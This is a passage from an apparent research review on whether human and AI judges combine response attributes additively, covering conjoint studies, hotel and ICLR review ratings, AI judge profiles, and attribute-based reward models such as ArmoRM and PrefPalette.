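|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 65% | 0.706 | 0.645 |
| 18 | 11.5% | 0.929 | 0.959 |
| 36 | 65% | 0.874 | 0.799 |
| 36 | 11.5% | 0.942 | 0.980 |

The simpler linear model does better than the part-worth model when the data are noisy and worse when they are clean. But Cattin and Punj also reran the estimates with the constraint that a higher level could never be worth less than a lower one. With 18 very noisy ratings, this raised the correlations to 0.799 for the linear model and 0.793 for the part-worth model, which removed nearly all of the linear model's advantage.

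Prior knowledge can also help with interactions. The analyst can estimate an interaction term and shrink it towards zero, rather than including it in full or omitting it. Multiplying the estimate by b² / (b² + σ²/n) minimizes the expected squared error. In the example with 16 ratings, this factor is 9/34 and the expected squared error is 6.6, compared with 9 for omitting the term and 25 for including it in full. To choose the factor, the analyst needs a reasonable guess at how large such interactions usually are.

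Hagerty's conclusion reverses when the aim is to predict market shares. The true model, even a complex one, is then much more likely to predict best. Averaging across people probably explains much of this. If 100 students share the 12-point interaction and their errors are independent, the squared error of their average estimate is 25/100 = 0.25, but omitting the interaction still adds a squared error of 9. Most reward models predict the judgments of many people together, so they are closer to the market-share case than to a single student with 18 cards.

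### With millions of judgments

The case for leaving out interactions gets weaker as the data grow. In *ConjointNet*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a linear conjoint model with neural networks on 15.2 million choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare, using about 70% of the choices for training. Their 42 input variables form more than 11,000 groups of three, but by Hagerty and Srinivasan's formula, estimating an interaction term for each group would add only about 0.1% of the noise variance to the expected error.

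The neural network predicted 78.9% of the held-out choices correctly, and the linear model predicted 71.9%. Interactions between attributes may not account for all of this 7-point difference. Zhang and colleagues describe the inputs as plain numbers, and a linear model of such inputs gives a fifth pedestrian the same value as the first. An additive model with a separate part-worth for each number of pedestrians might have narrowed the gap. The network also processed both options together, which a model that scores each option separately can't do.

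They also tested a network on choices between cars, where accuracy rose from 61.8% to 68.8%. But the area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases whatever cutoff separates yes from no, hardly changed (0.659 against 0.661). The improvement seems to come mainly from a better cutoff, so it is weak evidence of interactions.

Neither experiment tested predictions on combinations that were absent from the training data. In one part of the car data, 60 people judged all 45 pairs of the same ten cars, so a split by individual choices leaves every car in the training data. The networks' advantage was therefore measured on familiar profiles. Hagerty and Srinivasan's formula has the same limit because it assumes that new profiles come from the same mix as the old ones. If a combination never occurs in training, even 15 million choices may contain no information about how its attributes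 interact.

### Vetoes that look like additive preferences

Shoppers with many options often screen them first and compare only a few. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, cite evidence that knowing which options a person considers can explain 80% of the uncertainty in choice models. For example, if a shopper were equally likely to buy any of 32 products, predicting the purchase would take five yes-or-no questions. Learning that the shopper was considering only two of them would reduce that to one question, removing 80% of the uncertainty.

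Screening rules often involve vetoes, and an additive rule can represent some of them, as in the example of the cocaine investment. Another example is *elimination by aspects*, a rule that goes through the attributes in order and drops every remaining option that lacks the current one, unless they all lack it. If there are four attributes that an option either has or lacks, and the order is fixed, this rule chooses the same option as an additive rule with part-worths of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each part-worth is larger than the sum of the later ones, so even having all the later attributes can't make up for lacking an earlier one.

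Choosing by elimination can also give results similar to weighing attributes. *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives* finds elimination by aspects highly effective under a range of conditions for people whose true preferences are linear. When preferences are strongly compensatory, counting the attributes an option has and using elimination only to break ties works better. Choices alone may therefore not reveal whether someone was weighing attributes or eliminating options.

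In *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, Johnson and Meyer (1984) varied how many apartments people chose from, fitted an additive model to the choices, and analyzed the participants' accounts of their thinking. As the number of apartments changed, people used the attributes differently and the estimated part-worths shifted, as the researchers had expected. They had also expected predictive accuracy to drop, but it didn't.

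The shifting part-worths may still be a problem for reward models. Judges normally compare two answers at a time, but a developer may use the resulting scores to pick the best of a hundred. If people would screen a hundred answers differently from how they compare two, the weights learned from pairs could be wrong for choosing among a hundred.

### When every option is a compromise

Additive models do worse when options that are good on one attribute tend to be bad on another. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that this is normal in real decisions. An admissions committee can easily choose an applicant with high test scores and high grades over one with low scores and low grades, so the hard cases are applicants who are strong on one and weak on the other. Once we remove every option that another option beats on every attribute,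 the attributes of the remaining options are negatively correlated. In one dataset, the correlation between quality and low cost was −0.87 among the eight cars that remained.

Wrong weights then matter much more. Suppose two attributes have equal variances, a correlation of r, and true weights of w and 1 − w. A model that weights them equally explains this share of the variance in the true values:

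(1 + r) / (2[1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − r)]).

For true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the formula gives:

| Correlation between attributes | Variance explained by equal weights |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 0 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 57% |
| −0.75 | 36% |

At a correlation of about −0.93, McClelland puts the share at only 12.4%. When one attribute falls almost exactly as the other rises, their equally weighted sum is almost the same for every option, and the small remaining differences have little to do with the judge's preferences. At this correlation, if the larger true weight is above 0.58, ignoring the less important attribute works better than weighting the two equally.

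A reward model can do well on random pairs of answers, many of which have an obvious winner, but poorly on pairs of strong answers with different faults. Similarly, the self-explicated method did well with apartments partly because some apartments in the test sets were better than others on almost every attribute.

In 1989 Johnson, Meyer and Ghose warned that negative correlations also make additive models a poor substitute for screening rules. In an invented example, three answers score 10 and 2, 5 and 5, and 2 and 10 on accuracy and politeness, and a judge ranks them by the lower of their two scores. The judge picks the answer that scores 5 and 5, but no weighted sum with positive weights can, because the other two answers average 6 on each attribute and at least one of them must have a higher total. If the answers had instead scored 9 and 8, 6 and 5, and 3 and 2, the judge and every such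 weighted sum would have ranked them identically.

The problem may be less severe in practice, for two reasons. First, an additive rule doesn't have to use a weighted sum of raw scores. Adding the logarithms of the scores puts the middle answer first (3.22 against 3.00), so part-worths that level off at high scores can fix the problem in this example. Second, people may adapt. Decision researchers have predicted that the more negatively correlated the attributes are, the more people will weigh trade-offs instead of screening. If so, judges come closest to the additive rule in the situations where screening would most reduce its accuracy.

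### A survey on AI regulation

A recent experiment found only small interactions between attributes, and it was large enough to measure them precisely. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose between two proposals for regulating AI, nine times. Each proposal would promote either safety or innovation, come from either governments or technology firms, and apply at either the national or the international level. The survey included all eight possible profiles, so it tested the combination rule rather than predictions for untested combinations.

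A focus on safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points. The effects of the other two attributes, in favor of governments and the international level, were about a quarter as large. Lundgren and Tallberg then added interactions between pairs of attributes:

| Interaction | Percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and government | 1.3 | 0.077 |
| Safety and international | −0.4 | 0.541 |
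| Government and international | 0.7 | 0.347 |

None of the interactions is significant at the 5% level, and Lundgren and Tallberg consider the additive model a reasonable approximation. It certainly is for the effect of safety, but the 1.3-point interaction is over 40% of the main effect of government rather than firm authorship. If taken at face value, the interaction means that government authorship adds about 2.4 points to a proposal for innovation and 3.7 to one for safety. Both effects are positive, so they don't suggest a crossover. The interaction estimate is 1.77 times its standard error, so F is about 3.1, and by Hagerty and Srinivasan's criterion the term belongs in a model meant for prediction.

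Adding the interaction of all three attributes raised the interaction between safety and government to 2.3 points for national proposals (p = 0.027) and lowered it to about 0.4 for international ones. The three-way term was not significant, and one p-value of this size is not strong evidence in a model with four interactions.

About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. If they chose at random, they would have shrunk the main effects and the interactions in the same proportion, so inattention alone wouldn't explain why the interactions were relatively small. The results were similar, if anything slightly stronger, among those who passed.

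Studies of other topics have found larger interactions, including some involving the gender of congressional candidates in the Ono and Burden data. Clear cases are harder to find for commercial products, partly because most commercial studies were designed in ways that allowed them to measure few or no interactions. Many of them could not have detected, for example, that a buyer likes red on a sports car but not on a family car.

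Some interactions may also come from inexperience. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) shows that people who are unsure of their preferences and reason by analogy can make choices that seem to follow a complex, non-additive rule. For example, someone new to a subject might rate each option by how closely it resembles the one good example they know. Two features of that example would then seem worth more together than separately, even if the person would later value each on its own. An interaction found among inexperienced judges might not hold for experts, or for the same judges a year later.

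In the AI survey, the clearest reversals were between groups of respondents. People in Brazil slightly preferred regulation by technology firms, while those in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments. Chinese respondents favored national regulation, while respondents in five other countries favored international regulation. Preferences also varied by topic, as people preferred governments to firms for policing and warfare but had no clear preference between them for the workplace. An additive model of the pooled answers would miss these differences unless it let the part-worths vary by country and topic.

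## Records of people and AI judges who score both the parts and the whole

Hotel guests often rate cleanliness and location as well as the whole stay, and reviewers of scientific papers score soundness and presentation as well as giving an overall recommendation. An analyst can check how well each person's scores for the parts predict their overall rating. Such records can be much larger than a conjoint experiment, and the judges rate real hotels and papers rather than invented profiles. But no experimenter chose the combinations, which limits what an analyst can learn from them.

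### How far a sum can miss

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. These preferences, called *isotonic*, can include thresholds and any interaction except a crossover. Kitch and Shah ask how badly a standard model could misrepresent such a judge even with unlimited data and the best possible parameters.

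Their argument about additive models starts from a small table. With accuracy and clarity in place of their unnamed criteria, and the values multiplied by ten, it is:

| | Low clarity | Medium clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium accuracy | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| High accuracy | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The table violates double cancellation. Because 8 is greater than 7 and 3 is greater than 2, an additive rule would require the cell containing 4 to have a higher value than the cell containing 6. No part-worths can therefore reproduce the order of the values.

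An interaction term can get around this by letting the value of a step in accuracy depend on clarity. Kitch and Shah therefore also consider a broader class of models, which put each criterion through any rising curve, multiply the results within every possible group of criteria, and add up the products with any coefficients. Because the products reuse the same curves, a change in clarity must multiply the value of every accuracy step by the same factor. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the factors at the three lowest levels of clarity. Kitch and Shah construct a four-by-four table that no model in this class can fit, because some comparisons require s₁s₃ < s₂² and others require s₁s₃ > s₂².

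This doesn't rule out interaction models in general. A model with a separate interaction term for each pair of levels would fit the four-by-four table exactly. The problem can't arise with only two levels per criterion, because the products can fit any such table.

Kitch and Shah prove that the error doesn't vanish as levels and criteria are added, by filling larger tables with copies of the small ones. They describe the error as being as bad as random guessing "up to a constant factor", but the constants in their proofs are small. On a scale from 0 to 1, they guarantee a mean squared error of at least 1/4,608 when the number of levels is a multiple of four, or a typical error of about 0.015. For rankings, they guarantee that an additive model gets at least about one pair in 81 wrong, compared with one in two for guessing. Real judges may be harder to fit than these tables, but finding out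 requires data.

Third, the mix of answers in the data can by itself make a regression give different weights to two criteria that judges treat identically. Suppose judges give an answer 1 point if it is both right and clear and 0 otherwise, so both criteria count equally. The data contain 30 answers that are right but unclear, and 10 of each of the other three kinds. Ordinary linear regression then gives correctness a weight of 0.4 and clarity a weight of 0.6.

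### Assuming only that better is never worse

Kitch and Shah's own method lets the data decide how far to depart from a weighted sum. It looks for an isotonic function f and a linear function g that minimize

average of (f(x) − rating)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))².

The first average is over the ratings, and the second is over the combinations in the data. With λ = 0, the method fits the best isotonic function. Larger values of λ pull f toward a weighted sum, and an infinite λ makes f exactly linear. Kitch and Shah try 20 values of λ and keep the one that best predicts a held-out quarter of the data.

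For a combination missing from the data, the method usually predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that an isotonic function could give it, within the range of values already observed. In the earlier table of clarity and correctness, with values of 1, 2, 3 and 6, suppose the clear right answer (6) is untested. The method predicts 3, even lower than the additive rule's 4, because it never predicts a value above the highest one observed.

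The method assumes that improving an attribute never lowers the overall score. A confident wrong answer must therefore score at least as much as a hedged wrong answer (0) and at most as much as a confident right one (5), so the method predicts 2.5. This is further from the judges' −3 than the additive prediction of 1. The assumption rules out the crossover that causes the error, in which confidence raises the score of a right answer but lowers the score of a wrong one.

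The theoretical guarantees have the same gap. If the judge uses a weighted sum, the method's error is at most a constant multiple of linear regression's. For any other isotonic judge, the error tends to zero as the ratings accumulate, but only if every combination has some chance of appearing. The guaranteed bound also shrinks slowly, at a rate of N^(−1/d) for N ratings and d criteria, ignoring logarithmic factors. With six criteria, halving the bound takes about 64 times as many ratings.

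### Hotel ratings and paper reviews

Kitch and Shah tested the method on Tripadvisor reviews in which guests gave one to five stars overall and for six criteria, such as service, location and value. They report *prediction error*, the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, and *reducible error*, which is prediction error minus the lowest error any isotonic function could achieve on the test ratings.

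| Reviews | Prediction error, linear | Prediction error, new method | Reducible error, linear | Reducible error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2019 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Business trips | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Couples | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Families | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

In the 2019 reviews, reducible error fell by 69%, but prediction error fell by only 12%. Most of the prediction error comes from guests who gave the same six scores but different overall ratings, and no function of those scores can predict such differences.

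The 69% doesn't measure interactions either, because the linear model, like the one for the Moral Machine choices, gives every extra step the same value. In the fitted function, with the other criteria at three stars, going from one star to two mattered most for service, while going from four to five had almost no effect for service, location or value. A model with a separate part-worth for each number of stars could represent those curves, but Kitch and Shah don't report how well such a model performs.

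Clearer evidence of an interaction comes from 75,859 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of 2. Contribution accounted for 47% of the three scores' predictive power. Of the settings tried, λ = 0 had the lowest held-out error and the fully linear model had the highest.

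An extra point on one criterion raised the predicted rating by about 0.4 when the other two had scores of 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they had scores of 3 or 4. The criteria therefore reinforce one another, much as clarity added more to a right answer than to a wrong one in the earlier table. Kitch and Shah got similar results for 2025.

This interaction may be removable. For example, if the overall rating were proportional to the square of the total score, an extra point would add 2.7 times as much to a total of 9 as to a total of 3, yet an additive model would still rank every paper correctly. Comparing their method with an additive model whose output can follow any rising curve would help show whether the interaction is removable, but Kitch and Shah compare it on these reviews only with a plain weighted sum.

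The gain in accuracy was small in earlier years. For 2025, the new method lowered the prediction error from 1.280 to 1.257, a difference that is not statistically significant. It did not improve predictions of 3,850 ratings of robot designs for feasibility, novelty and overall quality.

Some of the reviewers were also AI systems. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses detector labels that mark 15,899 of the conference's roughly 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as AI-generated. That share is uncertain, since *Sem-Detect* (2026) classifies 5% of the reviews of about 600 papers as fully AI-generated, while the other detector finds 24%. AI reviewers can combine scores differently from human reviewers. Kitch and Shah fitted separate functions to human and AI reviews of the same 2024 papers, and the squared difference from the human function's ratings averaged 5.2 for Llama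 3.1's function and 1.0 for GPT-4o's. When one criterion's score varied and the others were held fixed, the human curves were close to straight lines, whereas GPT-4o's flattened toward the top when the other scores were 2 and steepened there when they were 3.

Reviewers' overall ratings also differ from the ratings that their community's fitted function gives for the same three scores, by a median of about 0.8 points. In a simplified process that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, replacing every rating with the fitted one would change 16% of the decisions. Part of the gap in ratings is surely legitimate, because a reviewer may have noticed something that none of the three criteria covers.

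### Stated priorities and actual ratings

People can also say how much they care about each attribute, as in the self-explicated method. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares such statements with ratings in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first used sliders to rate how important attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them. They then wrote prompts, each answered by up to four AI models, and rated the answers from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses.

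If the sliders are informative, people who put factuality first should reward factual answers more than other people do. To test this, the researchers needed a measure of each attribute, and they tried three. A *text proxy* is a simple calculation from the wording, such as the number of numerals and capitalized words per 100 words for factuality. A *lens composite* combines 12 text features, weighted by how well they predict people's perception of the attribute. An *attribute profile* is the average score that other participants gave to the AI model that wrote the answer. The table shows how many points the weight on an attribute rises when a person's priority for it is one standard deviation higher:

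| Measure of the attribute | Rise in weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Lens composite | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Attribute profile | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The zero probably reflects the proxies more than the participants. Numerals and capital letters had almost no relation to perceived factuality (a standardized association of 0.01), while longer answers seemed more factual (0.09). The attribute profiles also reflect specific priorities, not just general quality. When Chen and colleagues estimated each measure separately, the profiles gave a figure of 0.93, but pairing each priority with the profile of a different attribute gave −0.06. But a profile describes a model's answers in general, so it can't show that people reacted to the factuality of the particular answer they saw.

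Answer length, which no slider covered, had the strongest association with ratings. An answer that was one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points. This difference grew by 1.4 points for each additional standard deviation of prompt length and was 1.7 points larger in conversations about controversial topics, so the weight given to length depended on the prompt. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight.

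None of this personal information helped much in predicting choices. A pooled model, which ignores who the rater is, ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The most useful personal information raised that by 0.13 percentage points, and adding the sliders as weights on the text features lowered it by 0.23 points. Tastes differed, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to measure them. Weights estimated separately from each half of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02.

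Replacing the pooled linear model with a more flexible one raised accuracy by 1.11 points, of which 0.35 came from training on pairs instead of ratings. Curved effects and interactions among the text features together contributed roughly the other 0.76, still without any personal information. An additive model of these features therefore loses little accuracy on ordinary pairs, although it misorders about a third of them.

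### AI judges that agree on the parts

Judges may disagree about an answer because they see its attributes differently or weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on each of 87 attributes. They asked about each attribute in separate calls, once with the responses in each order, which took 182.7 million calls. When comparing two judges, they counted an attribute comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders. For the main figures, they left out two judges that strongly favored one position.

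Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. For one pair of home workout responses, 8 judges preferred the first and 11 the second. All 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 with a consistent answer found the first more insightful. Different weights on these two attributes would be enough to explain the split.

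Agreement was lower than average on some of the attributes that matter most. Among judges who chose different winners, agreement was 91.5% on harmfulness but only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy. Some of the disputes must therefore come from different readings of the response, which changing the weights would not resolve.

To isolate how judges combine attributes into an overall choice, Cao and colleagues selected cases in which two judges had at least 20 clear attribute comparisons in common and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. They may have given the attributes different weights, or differed in how the effect of one attribute depended on another. They also reported only which response had more of each attribute, so two judges who both found the first response clearer may have disagreed about how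 much clearer it was.

An additive logistic model predicted about 82% of the judges' overall choices from their attribute comparisons. The weights were stable within each judge, with split-half reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61.

The researchers then kept the attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels, which come from people, AI systems or benchmarks. Agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain was 4.0 points without one dataset whose labels were easy to guess from style. Reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges tested with 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning did better on three of them when it used all the labels. On the smallest judge, for example, fine-tuning reached 72.9% agreement, compared with 69.5% for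 reweighting. Cao and colleagues suggest that those three judges may rely on interactions between attributes or change their weights with the prompt. Fine-tuning's advantage doesn't show which explanation is right, because fine-tuning can also change how a judge processes the responses. The researchers leave models with interactions to later work.

The weight of each attribute also depends on who scores it. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, used scores on 12 attributes to predict human choices between answers to math and logic questions. On data from the website Chatbot Arena, the most influential attribute was plausibility when GPT-4o scored the answers, correctness when Gemini did, and completeness when people did.

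### Rubric totals and lawyers' preferences

A rubric total is usually a sum of points, so comparing it with direct preferences tests the parts, the points assigned to them and the adding all at once. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers evaluated AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had prompted one model to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer to each task. On each task, a lawyer either scored all three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

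| | Rubric | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with intended quality | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Higher-quality answer wins | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The gap in rank correlation looks larger than it is because each task has only three quality levels, so swapping two adjacent levels lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The win rates, which are easier to interpret, differ by about 13 percentage points.

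In about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria, the better and worse answers received the same number of points, so no rule for combining points could have used those criteria to separate them. When the points differed, the better answer more often got more. Adding up the points therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem. The prompts varied qualities such as nuance and analytical depth, which the rubrics may not have covered. Removing the negative points made little difference to the lawyers' totals but substantially improved GPT-5.4's, which suggests that the weights were part of the problem for this AI judge.

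Part of the advantage of direct comparison may come from a preference for longer answers, since the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons after reversing which answer was longer. Assuming that being longer helps an excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, they attribute about 66% of the above-chance preference for better answers to length. Some of this preference for length may be justified in legal work, because thorough answers tend to be long.

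### Halo effects, correlated attributes and missing combinations

In all these records, whoever scored the attributes had seen the whole item. This can produce a *halo effect*, in which the overall impression influences the scores for the parts. For example, a reviewer who has decided to reject a paper may also mark down its presentation.

Reviewers who shift their criterion scores toward their overall rating can make adding or averaging look better than it is. Suppose a paper deserves 4 for soundness and 2 for presentation, and the reviewer judges papers by their worse score, so the overall rating is 2 on the same scale. If the reviewer moves each criterion score halfway toward the overall rating, the recorded scores are 3 and 2. Their average misses the overall rating by 0.5, whereas the average of the original scores would miss it by 1. The error is halved in this way whatever rule the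 reviewer uses to reach the overall rating. A reward model whose scorers judge each attribute independently would not have its error reduced this way.

Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because good essays tend to be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore measures the correlation left between trait scores after a statistical model accounts for what it can. This correlation averaged 0.26 across 12 AI judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, it was near zero on one set of essays and about 0.26 on another. To limit halo effects, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has AI judges score one criterion at a time, as Cao and colleagues did. This keeps one score from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the entire response each time.

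It is also hard to estimate separate weights for attributes that usually occur together. In PRISM, the average correlation between the AI models' attribute profiles was 0.92, so a model that people found more factual than others was nearly always more helpful and fluent too. When two attributes have a correlation of r, estimating their separate weights takes 1 / (1 − r²) times as many ratings as when they are unrelated, or about 6.5 times as many for r = 0.92.

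Even a precise estimate compares different items, not two versions of the same item. The ICLR papers with high scores on two criteria may have had merits that no criterion covered, and those merits could account for part of the difference between 0.4 and 1.2 points. In PRISM, people scored attributes only for the response they chose, so there is no record of how they perceived the ones they rejected.

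Rare combinations hardly affect the usual measures of accuracy, and combinations that never occur in the data don't affect them at all. Suppose one review in 1,000 concerns a combination for which the model's prediction is wrong by 4 points on the ten-point scale. These reviews add 4²/1,000 = 0.016 to the average squared error. For the 2025 conference reviews, that error was about 1.26 with a standard error of 0.019, so an increase of 0.016 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

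## Reward models built from attribute scores, tested on held-out comparisons

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training, counting how often the preferred response gets the higher score. If they pick those comparisons at random, the prompts and responses are new, but most of the attribute combinations also appear in the training data. The published accuracy figures for the best-known reward models built from attribute scores come from such comparisons, not from combinations withheld from training.

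### Fixed and fitted weights

The simplest way to combine attribute scores is a weighted sum whose weights the developer sets in advance, as in most rubrics. Go and colleagues also used a weighted sum, but they fitted the weights of their 13 features to choices between whole responses. This was an early test of whether such a model beats a standard reward model, which learns a single overall score.

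They drew 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations with an AI assistant) and SHP (answers to questions that people posted online). After training, a small language model wrote 16 responses to each new prompt, and each reward model picked its favorite. Claude 2, an AI model that had played no part in scoring the features, then compared the favorite with a random response from the same 16. The table shows how often the favorite won:

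| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, features scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Weighted sum, features scored by Flan-T5 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard model built on Flan-T5 | 0.588 | 0.564 |

No test compared the two models based on Flan-T5 directly. The 0.742 means that the response with the highest weighted sum beat a random response 74% of the time. On HH-RLHF, the weighted sum's lead over the standard model is more than three times the standard error. On SHP, the lead is only 0.016, with a standard error of about 0.06, so the test shows no clear advantage.

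The weighted sum may have done better on HH-RLHF because it has only 14 coefficients to fit, whereas the standard model is a fine-tuned language model. When Go and colleagues trained two models of each kind on separate halves of the data, the two weighted sums agreed with each other much more closely than the two standard models did. Hagerty found that simple conjoint models have the same kind of advantage when data are scarce. Go and colleagues tested their models on new prompts, but they didn't withhold any combination of features.

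### Weights that change with the prompt

Safety matters a great deal when someone asks about poisons and hardly at all when someone asks for help with algebra, so no fixed set of weights suits every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that sets its weights anew for each prompt. A linear layer on top of a frozen language model first learns to predict 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from eight datasets. A small *gating network* then reads the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, which add up to 1. The researchers train this network on ten datasets of comparisons. The score of a response to prompt x is

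R = g₁(x)r₁′ + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉′,

where the g's are the weights and the r′s are the ratings after a correction for length. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one. They chose the multiple that removes the rank correlation with verbosity in one reference dataset. On responses where quality and verbosity are less closely related, the same correction would penalize length too heavily.

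Gating can represent an interaction between the prompt and an attribute of the response, such as giving accuracy more weight for factual prompts and originality more weight for creative ones. But for any single prompt the rule is still additive, so confident wording adds as much to a wrong answer's reward as to a right one's. And because no weight can be negative, a prompt can reduce an attribute's effect almost to zero but can't make a higher score on that attribute lower the reward.

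Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known preferred response. They compared it with the Bradley-Terry model from which they had taken its language model:

| RewardBench category | Bradley-Terry | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Overall (including older test sets) | 83.6 | 89.0 |

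The gain of 5.4 points can't be credited to the gating network alone, because ArmoRM also learned from additional data and the comparison has no version with fixed weights on the same 19 ratings. RewardBench's examples are new, and some may combine the 19 attributes in unfamiliar ways. The benchmark doesn't mark which ones, so ArmoRM's performance on them can't be separated from its average score.

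Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, replaced each predicted rating with a distribution of possible ratings and mixed the distributions using weights that depend on the prompt. This can distinguish an answer that half the judges love and half hate from one that everyone finds mediocre. On RewardBench, though, the score is the mean of the mixed distribution, so the model combines attributes by the same rule as ArmoRM. It scored 91.2 on the four main categories, similar to ArmoRM's 90.8.

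### Rewarding answers that are good on every attribute

A weighted sum lets a very harmless answer make up for being unhelpful. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, wanted answers that are good on all attributes at once. They count an answer as good on an attribute if judges would prefer it to a reference answer on that attribute. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of the reference answer. Their combined score is

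u = log sigmoid(r₁ − r₁_ref) + … + log sigmoid(rₙ − rₙ_ref).

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities. If judgments of the separate attributes are independent, u is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every one. Their example has two answers, which I have labeled with two attributes:

| Answer | Chance of being helpful | Chance of being harmless | Sum of rewards | Chance of being both |
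|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Uneven | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

Adding the rewards, measured from their references, produces a tie. The new rule favors the balanced answer.

The reference answers are necessary because Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they estimated a reference level from the rewards of the model's own responses to the same prompt. The choice of reference acts much like a weight, because an attribute with a low reference soon stops contributing and the others then determine the result.

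The rule imitates a logical "and" but is still additive, because each term depends on only one attribute. It changes the shape of the part-worths, which fall steeply below the reference and level off above it.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out that separate rewards can't determine the chance that an answer is good on every attribute, because the attributes may interact. Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being helpful and a 0.6 chance of being harmless. Its chance of being both could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on how often the same judges find it both helpful and harmless. If the two are independent, the chance is 0.36, below the uneven answer's 0.45, but the true order could be the reverse.

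In one experiment, the researchers generated up to 191 responses to a prompt and selected the one with the highest combined score. The new rule selected a response above the median on both helpfulness and harmlessness more often than the best weighted sum did. This measure already assumes that a good response must do well on both attributes. A separate model scored the two attributes one at a time, and nobody judged the whole response, so the experiment doesn't show whether people combine the attributes in this way. The experiment again tested new prompts but no new combinations of attributes.

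### Weights that depend on the response

A model of a judge who dislikes confident mistakes has to let the value of one attribute depend on the rest of the response. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) does this to predict which of two Reddit comments received more net votes. It uses 19 attributes, including politeness, humor and cultural values such as tradition.

The attribute scorers were trained on comments that a large language model had rewritten at different levels of one attribute while trying to leave everything else unchanged. This helps a scorer learn to recognize formality, for example, without mistaking length for it. Nobody voted on the rewrites, so the evidence of whether readers like formal jokes still comes from jokes that people posted.

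The preference model then uses attention to compute a weight for each attribute from the prompt and the comment together. It adds a weighted mixture of the scorers' internal representations to its own representation of the comment. The value of humor can therefore depend on what else the comment contains, and the model could in principle fit a crossover. During training, the researchers gradually withdrew the attribute information, so the finished model runs without the scorers.

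The reward model built from attribute scores chose correctly in 84.9% of pairs, averaged over 45 Reddit communities. A similar model without attributes reached 83.7%, and one that received the attribute scores as text reached 84.0%. The improvement is small, and interactions between attributes may not explain it, because a language model that receives the scores as text can also form interactions among them. An additive model of the same 19 scores would be a more useful comparison because it has no interactions.

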